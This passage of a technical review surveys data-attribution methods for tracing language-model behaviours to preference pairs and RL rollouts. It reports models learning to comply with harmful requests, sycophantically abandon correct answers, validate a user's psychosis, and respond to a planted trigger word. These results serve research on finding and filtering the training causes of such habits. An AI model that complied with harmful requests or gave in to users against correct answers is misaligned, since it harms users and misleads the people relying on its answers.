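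Here $\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}(z,\hat\theta)$ is the gradient of the example's loss, which for DPO is the loss of one preference pair. $H$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the average loss. Solving for the change in the weights and multiplying by the gradient of the behaviour gives the influence of $z$, in the form that Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, use:

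$$\mathcal{I}(z,\phi) = -\nabla_\theta \phi(\hat\theta)^{\top} H^{-1}\, \nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}(z,\hat\theta)$$

A positive value means that giving $z$ more weight would strengthen the behaviour. Removing one of $n$ examples corresponds to $\epsilon = -1/n$, so the predicted change is $-\mathcal{I}/n$.

The inverse Hessian corrects for how strongly the rest of the data constrains each weight. Suppose a network has two weights that affect the behaviour equally, and the loss has a curvature of 10 along the first and 0.1 along the second. Example P has a gradient of 2 along the first weight, and example Q has a gradient of 1 along the second. Using gradients alone, P has twice as much influence as Q. Dividing by the curvature gives 0.2 for P and 10 for Q, so Q has 50 times as much influence as P, because changing the second weight raises the loss on the other examples only slightly.

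For a model with 7 billion weights, the Hessian has 49 billion billion entries, so it is far too large to compute or invert. In 2023, Grosse and colleagues scaled influence functions up to large language models with an approximation called EK-FAC (eigenvalue-corrected Kronecker-factored approximate curvature). EK-FAC ignores interactions between layers and approximates the Hessian of each weight matrix by combining two much smaller matrices. One summarises the layer's inputs, and the other summarises the gradients at its output. EK-FAC then re-estimates the curvature along the directions that these two matrices define. For a 4,096 × 4,096 weight matrix, the exact block of the Hessian has about 281 trillion entries, while the two smaller matrices have about 34 million in total.

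The estimate would be inexact even with a perfect Hessian, because the derivation assumes that training reached a minimum of the loss and that the change to the training data is small. Preference training usually stops before reaching a minimum, and removing thousands of pairs is not a small change.

### From gradients to activations

The simplest shortcut is to replace $H$ with the identity matrix. This leaves a similarity between two gradients, like $K_\theta$, which is high if a training step on the example would also strengthen the behaviour. Several methods make this comparison practical by projecting the gradients onto a few thousand random directions. One of them, LESS, also accounts for the Adam optimiser.

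Both kinds of score need a definition of the behaviour, and researchers often use the probability of one particular answer. Kowal and colleagues argue that this favours training examples that merely share words with the test prompt. For one test prompt about violent revenge, ordinary influence functions picked out training data about legal terms and tax relief, which the prompt also mentioned. Their alternative, Concept Influence, keeps the formula but measures the behaviour as the activation along a direction $v$ at some layer, $\phi(\theta) = v^{\top}a(x_{\text{test}})$. The direction can come from a linear probe or a sparse autoencoder.

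Concept Influence is as slow as an ordinary influence function, at roughly 20 minutes per 1,000 examples. To find something faster, Kowal and colleagues again replaced the Hessian with the identity. The chain rule then gives

$$\mathcal{I}_v(z) \approx -\,v^{\top} M\, \nabla_a \mathcal{L}(z), \qquad M = J_{\text{test}}\,J_{\text{train}}^{\top}$$

where $\nabla_a \mathcal{L}(z)$ is the gradient with respect to the layer's activations, and each $J$ contains the derivatives of those activations with respect to the weights. If $M$ is also replaced with the identity, the score depends only on whether the example pushes its own activations along $v$. A researcher can approximate that push by subtracting the activations on the model's own answer from those on the training answer, which takes 142 seconds per 1,000 examples. Using the training answer alone takes 57 seconds.

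The matrix $M$ describes how an update on the training text carries over to the test text, so the fast methods discard the information about transfer between contexts. This fits the finding by Kowal and colleagues that these methods were competitive when the training data resembled the test, but weaker than gradient-based methods when the two differed greatly. The evidence comes from SFT. On mixtures of harmless and harmful examples, Concept Influence was the best of the four methods they compared. A model trained on the full dataset of insecure code scored about 1% for "evil" answers, while one trained on only the most influential part scored about 10%.

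A preference pair has a natural equivalent of these activation differences, because it already contains two responses. Xiao and Aranguri (2026), in *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, define one vector for the change in behaviour and one for each pair $d$:

$$v_{\text{behaviour}} = \bar a(p, y_{\text{after}}) - \bar a(p, y_{\text{before}}), \qquad v_d = \bar a(x_d, y_c) - \bar a(x_d, y_r)$$

Here $\bar a$ is the average activation over the tokens of a response. The first vector compares the model's responses to prompt $p$ before and after DPO, and the second compares the chosen response with the rejected one. All the activations come from the SFT model, so the vectors lie in the same space. The score of a pair is the cosine of the angle between its vector and the behaviour vector. The cosine ignores the vectors' lengths, so a pair whose responses barely differ can score as highly as one whose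 responses differ a lot.

### A harmful habit in OLMo 2

The best evidence that attribution works on real preference data comes from Xiao and Aranguri's study of OLMo 2 7B. After DPO, the model sometimes complied with harmful requests that included a harmless formatting instruction, such as a word limit. It still refused the same requests without the instruction, and the SFT model refused almost all of them either way. Nobody had deliberately trained the model to do this. To build the preference data, the developers sampled responses from 20 language models and asked GPT-4o to grade them. They used the best response as the chosen one and a random other response as the rejected one.

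Xiao and Aranguri averaged the behaviour vectors from 150 prompts that showed the habit. Adding this average to the SFT model's activations raised the model's rate of harmful answers to such prompts from zero to 29%, but had little effect on prompts without the formatting instruction. They then ranked all the pairs, removed the highest-scoring ones or switched their labels, and repeated the DPO training from the SFT model. For comparison, they also ranked the pairs with LESS, adapted to DPO, and with a judge model that rated how much more toxic the chosen response was than the rejected one.

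Without any change to the data, 7.6% of the retrained model's answers to 120 test prompts were harmful. The table gives the rate after each change.

| Pairs ranked by | 3,000 removed | 12,000 removed | 30,000 removed | 30,000 switched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 6.8% | 8.2% | 6.7% | 5.0% |
| Gradient similarity | 3.8% | 3.1% | 5.8% | 2.5% |
| Activation differences | 5.1% | 3.3% | 2.9% | 1.7% |
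| Judge model | 3.5% | 3.9% | 3.6% | 3.7% |

Removing the 30,000 pairs with the highest activation scores, about 8% of the dataset, lowered the rate to 2.9%, and switching their labels lowered it to 1.7%. The removal result is clearer evidence, because removing random pairs made little difference, while switching the labels of random pairs lowered the rate to 5.0%. Part of the reduction from switching may therefore come from weakening DPO in general. Switching also lowered accuracy on school mathematics questions from 72.5% to about 68%, regardless of which pairs were switched.

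The ranking of the methods is less certain. Activation differences did worse than both alternatives when Xiao and Aranguri removed only 3,000 pairs. With gradient similarity, the rate was about 3.1% after removing 12,000 pairs but 5.8% after removing 30,000. Xiao and Aranguri suggest that gradients become noisy for less similar pairs, but removing irrelevant pairs should have left the rate about the same. Perhaps some of the extra pairs taught the model to refuse, or perhaps the two training runs differed by chance. The published margins of error cover the choice of test prompts but not variation between runs, and the results for random removal differ by up to 1.5 points.

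Ranking the whole dataset with activations took about 12 hours on an H100 graphics processor and cost around $30, compared with $320 for gradients and $500 for the judge model. These figures exclude the cost of finding the 150 prompts. To find them, Xiao and Aranguri had both versions of the model write 100 answers to each of 8,000 prompts, both with and without a formatting instruction, and had a judge score the roughly 3.2 million answers. The gradient method relied on the same 150 prompts, but the judge model didn't need them.

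In most of the highest-ranked pairs, the chosen response complied with a harmful request and the rejected one refused, so someone who knew to read those pairs could partly see the cause. But the SFT model's rate was near zero, so the 2.9% that remained after filtering must have come from the other 348,000 pairs.

### Filtering that barely changed the model

Rosser and Lee expected similar results from SFT data and didn't get them. In *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect* (2026), they took the version of Olmo 3 7B from before SFT and trained a small LoRA adapter on about 25,000 SFT examples. They chose seven behaviours that became more common:

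- bold text and other formatting
- presenting both sides of an argument
- references to ethical frameworks
- politically liberal answers
- answers friendly to the Chinese government
- assuring users that their feelings are valid
- refusing harmful requests and redirecting the user

For each behaviour, they ranked the examples using EK-FAC, a linear probe, activation differences and a judge model. They then removed the top 10% or 25%, retrained the adapter and compared the result with that of removing examples at random.

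For most behaviours, no method did better than removing examples at random. Only 50 examples, about 0.2% of the total, combined "valid" with a word like "feelings", yet removing 2,500 highly ranked examples did not make the model validate feelings any less. In a more direct test, Rosser and Lee deleted the markers for bold text from all the training data, and the share of answers with bold text did not fall. The exception was refusal, which decreased when they removed the examples identified by either the probe or the judge model.

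To check that the methods could work at all, Rosser and Lee created a case with a known cause. They mixed 6,000 examples of risky financial advice, which produce emergent misalignment, with 6,000 harmless conversations. Each method then chose 6,000 examples to remove.

| Method | Risky examples removed | Misaligned answers after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| No removal | 0 | 18.7% |
| Random choice | 3,019 | 13.9% |
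| EK-FAC | 4,249 | 12.2% |
| Activation differences | 4,058 | 6.1% |
| Probe | 4,583 | 2.7% |
| Judge model | 5,837 | 0.0% |

So the failures on the other behaviours don't mean that the probe and the judge model were useless. EK-FAC did poorly even here, although it removed more of the risky examples than activation differences did. This test was much easier than the main experiment because half of the data was harmful, nearly all of the harm came from one topic, and each method could remove half of the dataset. A method that passes it can find a large, distinct group of bad examples, but it might not find a cause spread thinly over many topics.

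The main experiment also has limits. It used about 1% of the SFT data, and only 49% of the resulting model's answers counted as usable assistant replies, compared with 98% for the published model. Above all, Rosser and Lee tested SFT, not preference training, so their result can't show that filtering preference pairs would fail.

### Sycophancy spread through a preference dataset

Blank and colleagues applied Xiao and Aranguri's method to the DPO data of Olmo 3, looking for the preference pairs that made the model give up correct answers when a user objected. Removing 60,000 pairs, nearly a quarter of the dataset and twice as many as in the OLMo 2 study, did not reduce the behaviour.

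In their version of the method, they took the activations for the new responses from the DPO model instead of the SFT model. Xiao and Aranguri had tried this too, and steering with the resulting vector produced harmful answers 19% of the time, compared with 29% for the standard vector. A weaker vector could have made the ranking worse.

A second method, logit-linear selection, also failed. It gives a language model a system prompt that describes the behaviour, then scores each pair by how much the prompt raises the probability of the chosen response relative to the rejected one. Blank and colleagues trained one model on the 25,000 highest-scoring delta-learning pairs, which have a strong model's answer as chosen and a weak model's as rejected, and another on 25,000 random ones. With Olmo's usual settings, the two models gave in to users equally often. With more aggressive settings, the selected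 pairs raised the rate by less than three points. The method worked on a different preference dataset, Tulu 2.5.

Training on random samples shows why filtering is so hard here. Blank and colleagues found that about 75,000 random delta-learning pairs were enough to make the model as sycophantic as the full DPO stage did, and that the rate of sycophancy rose steadily with the number of pairs. Suppose each of 1,000 pairs adds 0.04 points to a behaviour, for a total of 40. Because the pairs contribute equally, removing any 100 leaves 36 points, and even a perfect ranking can do no better than a random one.

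The signal also comes largely from the contrast between the chosen and rejected responses. SFT on the chosen responses alone raised sycophancy less than half as much as DPO did. Six other methods that use both chosen and rejected responses raised it at least as much as DPO. Someone who read only the chosen responses would miss much of what a model learns from the pairs. Similarly, the earlier *Attributing Learned Concepts in Neural Networks to Training Data* (2023) found no small set of examples that was critical to learning a concept.

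### Taught by all the data or already present

Rosser and Lee offer two explanations for their failures. Either every example teaches a little of the behaviour, or the model had already learned it and almost any training as an assistant brings it out. Under either explanation, removing a tenth of the data would have little effect.

Rosser and Lee's other experiments favour the second explanation for several of the seven behaviours. Training the adapter only on programming problems still produced more liberal answers and more balanced arguments. Starting the untrained model's reasoning with the word "Okay" closed the whole gap for some behaviours. These results are consistent with a model that already has an assistant persona and needs only a small change to adopt it. Refusal did not increase after training on programming alone, but it did when they added the examples their methods had linked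 to it. This agrees with the OLMo 2 study, where the habit also concerned refusal and was plainly visible in the responsible pairs. Attribution seems to work best when the model needs examples of a behaviour to learn it.

Validating feelings fits neither group well. Rosser and Lee's tests suggest that the model really did learn it from SFT, yet they couldn't filter it out. Filtering worked somewhat better when they started from an earlier version of Olmo 3, before the extra rounds of training that included data for assistants. So earlier exposure may be part of the reason filtering failed even for this behaviour.

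Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) argue in *Don't Blame The Preferences* that most sycophancy is present before preference training. They ran three sycophancy tests on successive versions of three open models, Olmo 3, Tülu 3 and SmolLM3. In all nine comparisons, the SFT model's score was at least 92% of the model's score after preference training. Preference training raised the score in only four of the nine, by 4.2 points on average.

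When users disputed correct answers about mathematics and medicine in one test, Olmo 3 gave in 60.5% of the time after SFT and only slightly more often, 63.8%, after DPO. Blank and colleagues had measured a rise from 12% to 32% on the same two models. The tests apply different amounts of pressure, which could explain the gap. Blank and colleagues used a single objection to a multiple-choice answer, while Yang and colleagues used four increasingly forceful rebuttals, ending with a citation. If a model already gives in to most strong pressure, becoming more willing to give in to mild pressure will hardly change its score on a test that uses strong pressure.

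Yang and colleagues also scored the training data along a sycophancy direction. SFT and preference data had similar average scores, but Olmo 3 saw about 17 times as many SFT examples, so they conclude that SFT gave the model more exposure to sycophancy. They acknowledge that such scores can't establish a cause. The comparison treats a preference pair like an SFT example, although DPO trains on the difference between the pair's two responses. Chosen responses scored higher than rejected ones in all three models. The direction may also capture more than sycophancy, because the highest-scoring data tended to contain warm words such as "glad" and "fun".

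The experiment with swapped labels is better evidence about Olmo 3's preference stage. If training had only brought out an existing habit, it should not have needed 75,000 pairs, and the habit should not have nearly disappeared when only the labels changed. A weak signal in nearly all the pairs is the more convincing explanation for this behaviour, even though the model already had some of the habit.

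A developer facing such a signal may do better to change how the pairs are made than to search for bad ones. Blank and colleagues recommend choosing teacher models that are about equally sycophantic. In OLMo 2, Xiao and Aranguri identified the four source models most overrepresented among the high-ranked pairs and removed every pair with a response from any of them. With the best of their rankings, harmful answers fell to 1.2%, the lowest rate in the study. But those four models wrote about 93,000 of the chosen responses, so this removed at least a quarter of the data, and the researchers did not remove the same number of pairs at random for comparison.

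### Why the top of a ranking explains so little

Even where filtering works, the highest-ranked pairs don't fully explain the behaviour. *Where Do LLM Values Come From?* makes this argument with a case in which Olmo 3 began to validate a user's psychosis after DPO. Xiao and Aranguri's method gave the highest score to a pair in which complying was preferred over refusing, and the lowest score to a pair in which refusing was preferred. The ranking doesn't show why the model learned from the first pair and not from the second. Some pair will also rank highest for any behaviour, including behaviours that training made rarer.

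If 520 pairs in a dataset each strengthen a behaviour by one point and 480 each weaken it by one point, the behaviour grows by 40 points overall. In a second dataset with those numbers reversed, it shrinks by 40. The net change depends on all the pairs, but the 100 highest-ranked pairs could be identical in both datasets, so a reader who inspects only those cannot tell whether the behaviour grows or shrinks.

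The OLMo 2 data contains pairs that favour opposite behaviours. According to an account of *Probe-Based Data Attribution* published by Goodfire, where Aranguri works, the pairs' scores ranged from −0.63 to 0.59. In the lowest-scoring pairs, the preferred response was a refusal, the opposite of what the model learned. These pairs may have had less influence because there were fewer of them or because their prompts were less like the test prompts. The model may also have learned a general rule of being helpful that outweighed them.

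Accurate contributions would settle part of this, because a developer could add them up. Cosine similarities can't be added up, since a score of 0.5 doesn't correspond to any particular change in the rate of harmful answers. Forecasts from the whole dataset are meant to estimate the balance directly. Researchers can also measure it by retraining, if they remove the pairs at the bottom of the ranking as well as those at the top. Kowal and colleagues did this for SFT and found that removing the least influential examples made the unwanted trait stronger.

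All of these methods need a fixed list of examples to rank. Reinforcement learning has no such list, because removing one rollout changes the policy that generates the next.

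## Tracing a behaviour when the model generates its own training data

Removing one answer from training changes the policy that generates the later answers, so the effect of the removal can grow from round to round. Suppose a model generates 1,000 answers in each round, 1% of them mention a goblin, and training on each goblin answer raises that rate by 0.01 percentage points. The ten goblin answers in the first round raise the rate to 1.1%, so the next round contains about eleven, and the rate keeps growing by a tenth every round. Leaving out one goblin answer in the first round lowers the rate by only 0.01 points at first, but every later round then has slightly fewer goblin answers. After 20 more rounds, the rate is about 0.067 points lower than it would have been. If the later answers had been fixed in advance, the gap would have stayed at 0.01 points.

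With GRPO, removing a rollout also changes the advantages of the others in its group. In the earlier group with scores of 0.9, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4, the second response had an advantage of zero. Without the best response, the mean falls to 0.5 and the second response's advantage becomes +1.22, so training now reinforces it. Researchers therefore have to specify whether they remove a rollout before or after computing the advantages.

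### Attribution within one round

*A Snapshot of Influence* (Hu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) avoids much of this difficulty by studying PPO one round at a time. In each round, PPO collects a set of records with the current policy, then takes several gradient steps on them. The records don't change within a round, so methods for fixed datasets still apply there.

In a game or a robot simulation, a record is one action in one situation, together with its advantage. In a language model, it is a whole response. The score of a record $z$ adds up gradient similarities over the steps that used it:

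$$S(z) = \sum_{j:\,z\in B_j} \nabla_\theta\phi(\theta_j)\cdot\nabla_\theta J(z,\theta_j)$$

$B_j$ is the batch at step $j$, $\theta_j$ contains the weights at that step, and $J$ is the PPO objective for the record, which training is meant to increase. As before, $\phi$ measures the behaviour of interest, and can be the log-probability of a particular action in a particular situation. To measure performance in general, Hu and colleagues instead average the log-probabilities of many actions, weighting each by that action's advantage.

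With the first choice of $\phi$, they traced how a policy in a driving simulator learned to slow down behind another car. Early in training, the most influential records were those in which slowing down had a positive advantage or another action had a negative one, regardless of the traffic. Later, the most influential records came from similar situations, where a car was close ahead. Near the end, most scores were close to zero and dominated by noise. The records that first teach a behaviour may therefore come from a wider range of situations than those that later refine it.

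With the second choice, Hu and colleagues looked for records that harmed learning in a small grid game. The most harmful records often had inaccurate advantages, such as a positive advantage for a bad move. They confirmed this by playing many extra games from the same positions.

They acknowledge that their scores have no clear counterfactual meaning. A high score shows that a record pushed the policy towards a behaviour in one round, but not how common the behaviour would have been at the end of training without that record.

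### Filtering out harmful rollouts

If the scores identify harmful records, training should go better without them. Hu and colleagues removed records with negative scores in each round before updating the policy. Across their control tasks, the policy matched the performance of ordinary training in 20% to 67% fewer rounds, while removing records at random made training worse. They also used the filter while training GPT-Neo, a language model with 2.7 billion weights, to write less toxic text. The filter removed about half of the responses, and the model outperformed ordinary training in less than half as many rounds.

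Shu, Zhang and Hullman (2026) apply the idea to reasoning in *Learning from the Right Rollouts*. They compute a gradient on a validation set of solutions that people prefer, drop every rollout whose gradient points against it, and give more weight to the remaining rollouts with higher scores. They tested five models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, and the improvement was statistically significant in 36 of 45 settings. The smallest model answered 46.1% of school mathematics questions correctly, compared with 40.3% when trained with ordinary PPO.

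Among rollouts with correct final answers, GPT-4o flagged flawed reasoning more often in those with negative scores. The scores therefore seem to detect flaws that a reward for the final answer misses. But the method also uses validation solutions, which ordinary PPO doesn't, and that extra guidance may explain part of the improvement.

Zhu, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Data-Efficient RLVR via Off-Policy Influence Guidance*, rank prompts instead of rollouts. Keeping the scores up to date would require new responses to every prompt, and in their setup generating a batch took 320 seconds, while training on it took 36. They therefore reuse responses from the starting model, which is reasonable only while the model being trained stays close to it. A model with 1.5 billion weights learned 2.66 times as fast, counted in training steps, when each stage used only the best-ranked 10% of prompts.

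Faster training is indirect evidence that the attribution scores are accurate. A filter can help even if many individual scores are wrong, as long as it removes more harmful rollouts than useful ones. These experiments also measured improvement in qualities that the developers were deliberately training, so they didn't test whether the scores could be used to trace an unintended behaviour to its source.

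### Following a rollout into later rounds

Liu, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *RL-IF*, extend attribution beyond a single round. They define the effect of removing a record $z$ from one gradient step as

$$\text{RL-LOO}(z) = \phi\big(\theta_T^{-z}\big) - \phi\big(\theta_T\big)$$

Here $\theta_T$ are the final weights, and $\theta_T^{-z}$ are the weights that training would have produced if it had skipped $z$ at that step and then continued with new rollouts from the changed policy. The sign convention is the opposite of the one for preference pairs, so a negative value means that $z$ strengthened whatever $\phi$ measures.

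RL-IF estimates this quantity without retraining by following the difference $\Delta$ between the two sets of weights. At first, $\Delta$ is just the missing push, $\frac{\eta}{b}\nabla_\theta\ell(z,\theta)$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate, $b$ the batch size and $\ell$ the loss. In each later round, step $j$ changes it to

$$\Delta_j = \underbrace{\Big(I-\frac{\eta}{b}H_j\Big)\Delta_{j-1}}_{\text{optimisation}}\;\underbrace{-\,\frac{\eta}{b}\sum_{x\in B_j}\nabla_\theta\ell(x,\theta_{j-1})\,\big(\nabla_\theta\log P(x\mid\theta_0)\cdot\Delta_0\big)}_{\text{sampling}}$$

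$I$ is the identity matrix, and $H_j$ contains the second derivatives of the loss, summed over the batch. $\theta_0$ and $\Delta_0$ are the weights and the difference at the start of the round, when the policy generates its rollouts. $P$ is the probability of a rollout.

The optimisation term accounts for how the same rollouts push differently on different weights. The sampling term accounts for the change in the rollouts. Its dot product is positive if the changed policy would have been more likely to write $x$, in which case the push from $x$ counts for more. Only the optimisation term applies for the rest of the round in which $z$ was removed, because that round's rollouts already exist. In the goblin example, the optimisation term keeps the gap at 0.01 points, and the sampling term makes it grow by a tenth each round.

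After the last step, the estimate is $\nabla_\theta\phi(\theta_T)\cdot\Delta_T$. One backward pass through a saved training run gives the scores of all its records.

A record's effects in later rounds can reverse a judgement based on one round. In LunarLander, a game about landing a spacecraft, Liu and colleagues removed individual records and measured the effect after different numbers of rounds. Records that helped steady the lander could look harmful at first but improve the policy in the long run. Attribution within one round also tended to overvalue actions late in a game.

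To test the scores more widely, Liu and colleagues trained two simulated robots, Ant and HalfCheetah, for two rounds. They removed 100 random groups of 4,096 records, one group at a time, and retrained 32 times without each group, generating new rollouts in the second round. They compared the measured effect of removing each group with the sum of its scores. In FrozenLake, a grid game, they tested removing single records. The table gives rank correlations for Ant and HalfCheetah and ordinary correlations for FrozenLake.

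| Scoring method | Ant | HalfCheetah | FrozenLake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient similarity, as in one-round attribution | 0.06 | 0.14 | 0.54 |
| RL-IF without the sampling term | 0.19 | 0.22 | 0.46 |
| Full RL-IF | 0.19 | 0.22 | 0.69 |

RL-IF did better than gradient similarity, but correlations of about 0.2 are weak. The retraining results are noisy, so even perfect scores might not reach a correlation of 1. Still, someone who relied on these scores would often misjudge which of two groups mattered more.

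The sampling term made no difference for the robots. Liu and colleagues prove that its effect stays limited under certain conditions, including a learning rate that falls over time. The term seemed to matter more in FrozenLake, where the learning rate was 50 times as high, so the policy could change faster between rounds. However, the margins of error there were large for the two methods without the term.

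### From simulated robots to language models

Liu and colleagues also used RL-IF to filter rollouts while training GPT-Neo to be less toxic. They used one classifier to reward harmless 30-token continuations and another to evaluate the model on 200 toxic Wikipedia comments. On average, filtered training reduced toxicity more than three times as fast as ordinary training and more than twice as fast as the one-round filter. At the same level of toxicity, the filtered model's text was no less fluent or varied.

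The comparison may be unfair to the one-round filter, because both filters used a discard setting of 10%, whereas Hu and colleagues removed about half of the responses in their own toxicity experiment. More importantly, the comparison used RL-IF without the sampling term and followed each rollout's effect for only two of the 300 rounds, so it hardly tests the part of the method designed for data that the model generates itself. It also didn't check the scores against retraining, so the correlations for the robots and the grid game can't be assumed to hold for language models.

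A language model usually starts with strong habits and changes slowly in preference training, so the sampling term may stay small over a few rounds. Over hundreds of rounds, though, a rare habit could spread as the goblin answers do. A language model's response also contains many tokens, most of which may have nothing to do with the behaviour, whereas a robot's record contains one action.

The optimiser is another source of error, because the formula for RL-IF assumes plain gradient descent rather than Adam or its variant AdamW. In *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026) measured how much this matters in supervised training, where the dataset is fixed. For Llama 3.2-1B, scores that assumed plain gradient descent had rank correlations of 0.16 to 0.33 with the results of retraining, depending on the learning rate. Scores that accounted for AdamW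 reached 0.28 to 0.67. The AdamW scores were least accurate at the highest learning rate, and in smaller networks they also became less accurate when more training followed the removed example. The optimiser may also explain part of RL-IF's low correlation in the robot experiments, which used Adam.

### A planted trigger word

*Which Rollout Taught It That?* (Nautiyal, 2026) tests attribution on a learned behaviour with a known cause. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct learned to respond to the made-up word "frobnitz" with another made-up word, "QZXBT". Ten SFT examples, repeated over 200 steps, introduced the association before 1,000 steps of GRPO. During the first 200 GRPO steps, a random half of the rollouts were eligible for an 8-point bonus if they contained QZXBT. An attribution method should identify the rollouts that received the bonus.

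Nautiyal trained the model with three random seeds. The final versions wrote QZXBT in response to 100%, 40% and 70% of 20 test prompts.

An earlier version of the experiment, in which the bonus lasted throughout training, provides evidence that these rollouts matter. Retraining without the rewarded rollouts lowered the final rate by 35, 15 and 30 percentage points on the three seeds. Removing the same number of other rollouts had no effect. On the first seed, the rate was still about 65% without the rewarded rollouts, because SFT had already taught the association.

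BehaviorTrace, the test suite that Nautiyal released, first ranks training steps. It computes one gradient per step and assigns it to every rollout in that step. It then selects the top-ranked rollouts, taking the same number as had received the bonus. The table shows the percentage of selected rollouts that had received the bonus.

| Ranking method | Seed 0 | Seed 1 | Seed 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient direction (cosine with the behaviour's gradient) | 40.4 | 38.3 | 42.1 |
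| TracIn | 40.2 | 39.2 | 41.3 |
| TRAK-style | 39.9 | 38.4 | 41.5 |
| Gradient size only | 42.2 | 39.6 | 38.5 |
| Random | 8.7 | 10.0 | 8.1 |

The first three methods compare each step's gradient with one for the trigger behaviour, and they do more than four times as well as chance. But the fourth, which ranks by gradient size and uses no information about the behaviour, beat all three on two seeds. About 43% to 47% of the rollouts in the first 200 steps had received the bonus, so picking rollouts at random from those steps would have done better than any method in the table.

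### Why gradient size points to the right steps

GRPO divides by the standard deviation of a group's rewards, so scores of 0, 0, 0 and 8 produce the same advantages as scores of 0, 0, 0 and 0.1: −0.58, −0.58, −0.58 and +1.73. If all four scores are equal, every advantage is zero. This experiment used no KL penalty, so such a group contributes no gradient.

The size of a step's gradient therefore depends heavily on how many groups contain any difference in reward, and much less on how large the differences are. Because Nautiyal gave the bonus to a random half of the rollouts, two responses with QZXBT could receive different rewards. This created differences in many early groups, which made the gradients larger in those steps. Ranking steps by gradient size was enough to find them, without any information about what the model was learning.

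The shared gradient also gives all rollouts in a step the same score, so no method can separate the rewarded rollouts from the rest. Within the early steps, every method came within about three points of chance, and even a perfect ranking of steps would have reached only 55% to 58%.

### Fluency and unstable results for single rollouts

Nautiyal computed a separate gradient for each response to distinguish between responses within a step. The training logs did not include the text of the responses, so this test used new ones from a version of the model saved at step 100. For pairs of responses to the same prompt, one with QZXBT and one without, Nautiyal measured how often each score ranked the response with the word higher, where 0.5 is chance.

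On the third seed, gradient direction scored 0.67, while gradient size and fluency (the average log-probability of a response's tokens) both scored 0.72. On the other seeds too, fluency did at least as well as every gradient method. By step 100, between 82% and 93% of responses contained QZXBT, so a response without it tended to have a low probability. Any score related to probability would therefore appear to detect the behaviour.

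Nautiyal then corrected for fluency statistically.

| Score after correcting for fluency | Seed 0 | Seed 1 | Seed 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient direction | 0.49 | 0.62 | 0.63 |
| Gradient size | 0.73 | 0.52 | 0.74 |

Someone who had run only the first seed would have concluded that gradient direction is uninformative and gradient size is very informative, while the second seed suggests the opposite. Sampling new responses from the second seed's saved model also lowered the score for gradient direction from 0.62, which was clearly above chance, to 0.53, which was not. Sampling noise could explain that drop, but the differences in gradient size between seeds are too large to be noise.

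The most encouraging result came when Nautiyal compared the gradient of a single token, the trigger word in the model's responses, with a target gradient computed from places where the word occurred naturally. The cosine similarity was positive on all three seeds, at 0.23, 0.11 and 0.30. With a target that artificially placed the word at the start of a reply, it was −0.03, 0.00 and −0.11. The information needed to trace the behaviour may therefore be present in the word's own gradient but get lost among the other tokens of a response. However, the model uses the same weights to read and write this word, which may make the gradients easier to match. A habit such as flattery also has no single word whose gradient could be compared.

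These results come from a preprint by one independent researcher, who used one model of 1.5 billion weights and one planted word that SFT had already introduced. Nautiyal tested only one targeted method on single rollouts and didn't test RL-IF at either level. The explanation for gradient size is specific to GRPO's normalisation and may not apply to PPO. A simple text search could find nearly all the rewarded rollouts, so the experiment can't show how useful attribution would be for a behaviour with no obvious wording. It does show that a method can appear to work for reasons unrelated to the behaviour, which a random filter, the usual control in the filtering studies, wouldn't have revealed.

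### What a credible claim needs

Someone who claims to have found the rollouts that taught a model to flatter users should show that flattery becomes less common when training is repeated without those rollouts. The model has to generate new rollouts during the repeated run, since reusing the old ones would hide how the removal changes what it generates later. The run also needs to be compared with one that leaves out the same number of other rollouts. Where retraining is too expensive, researchers can at least test the method on a behaviour they planted, such as a response to a trigger word, though success there is weak evidence that the method would work for flattery.

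The method should also outperform rankings that contain no information about flattery, such as gradient size, fluency and position in training. The result should hold across several seeds and several sets of responses. In Nautiyal's experiment, the final rate of the planted behaviour varied by 60 points between seeds, more than it changed when its known cause was removed.

Doing the original run and the two removal runs with three seeds each takes nine full training runs. A developer who can do only one or two would probably learn more by retraining without the suspected reward. This tests whether that reward caused the behaviour, and the developer doesn't have to identify the responsible rollouts.

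## Predicting from the data what training will teach

A developer can retrain without a suspected reward only after someone suspects it, and by then the model may already have learned the behaviour. Some researchers therefore try to predict what a model will learn from its preference data before training begins. This is a harder test of understanding than explaining the behaviour afterwards, because training can prove a prediction wrong, while attribution always ranks some preference pair highest, whether or not that pair caused the behaviour.

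One correct forecast is weak evidence that a forecasting method works, because a guess that a behaviour will become more common is right about half the time by luck. The main studies therefore forecast hundreds of changes and compare the forecasts with what happened.

### Describing preferences in plain language

Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, describe preference datasets without deciding in advance which qualities to look for. They convert each response in a pair into a text embedding, a list of numbers that summarises its meaning, and subtract one embedding from the other. A sparse autoencoder then learns 32 features that describe these differences, using about four of them for each pair. A language model names each feature from five example pairs, and the researchers discard names that don't predict where the feature is active. They then estimate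 how much each feature changes a response's chance of winning, holding the difference in length fixed.

They applied this to seven datasets after removing questions with objectively correct answers. In LMArena, where website visitors choose between two models' answers, refusing a request lowered the chance of winning by 31 percentage points. In Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness dataset, going along with violent or illegal requests lowered it by 14 points. A developer who mixes the two datasets trains on conflicting preferences.

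The features miss a good deal of what a reward model can learn from these datasets. On average, they achieved 67% of a reward model's improvement over chance in predicting the labels.

A description of a preference can also be misleading. In the Community Alignment dataset, responses that emphasised environmental sustainability were 34 points less likely to win, although 75% of the annotators placed themselves in the political centre or on the left. Movva and colleagues read the examples and concluded that sustainability was mostly irrelevant to what the users had asked. A model trained on these labels might still learn to avoid the subject when it is relevant.

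To test whether the LMArena votes could make a model unsafe, Movva and colleagues trained a reward model on them and then swapped the labels of up to 1,000 pairs in which a refusal had typically lost. The reward model's accuracy on safety questions rose from 8.9% to 46.2% (chance is 25%), with no clear loss on other questions. This is good evidence that the original labels taught the reward model to prefer unsafe answers. They didn't train a policy, so they couldn't show how much of that preference a policy would learn.

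### From response pairs to a forecast

In their main experiment, Bhalla and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on Olmo 3's SFT data, then made forecasts from Olmo 3's roughly 260,000 preference pairs before training the model on them with DPO. Their SAE has about 65,000 features and takes the SFT model's own activations as input.

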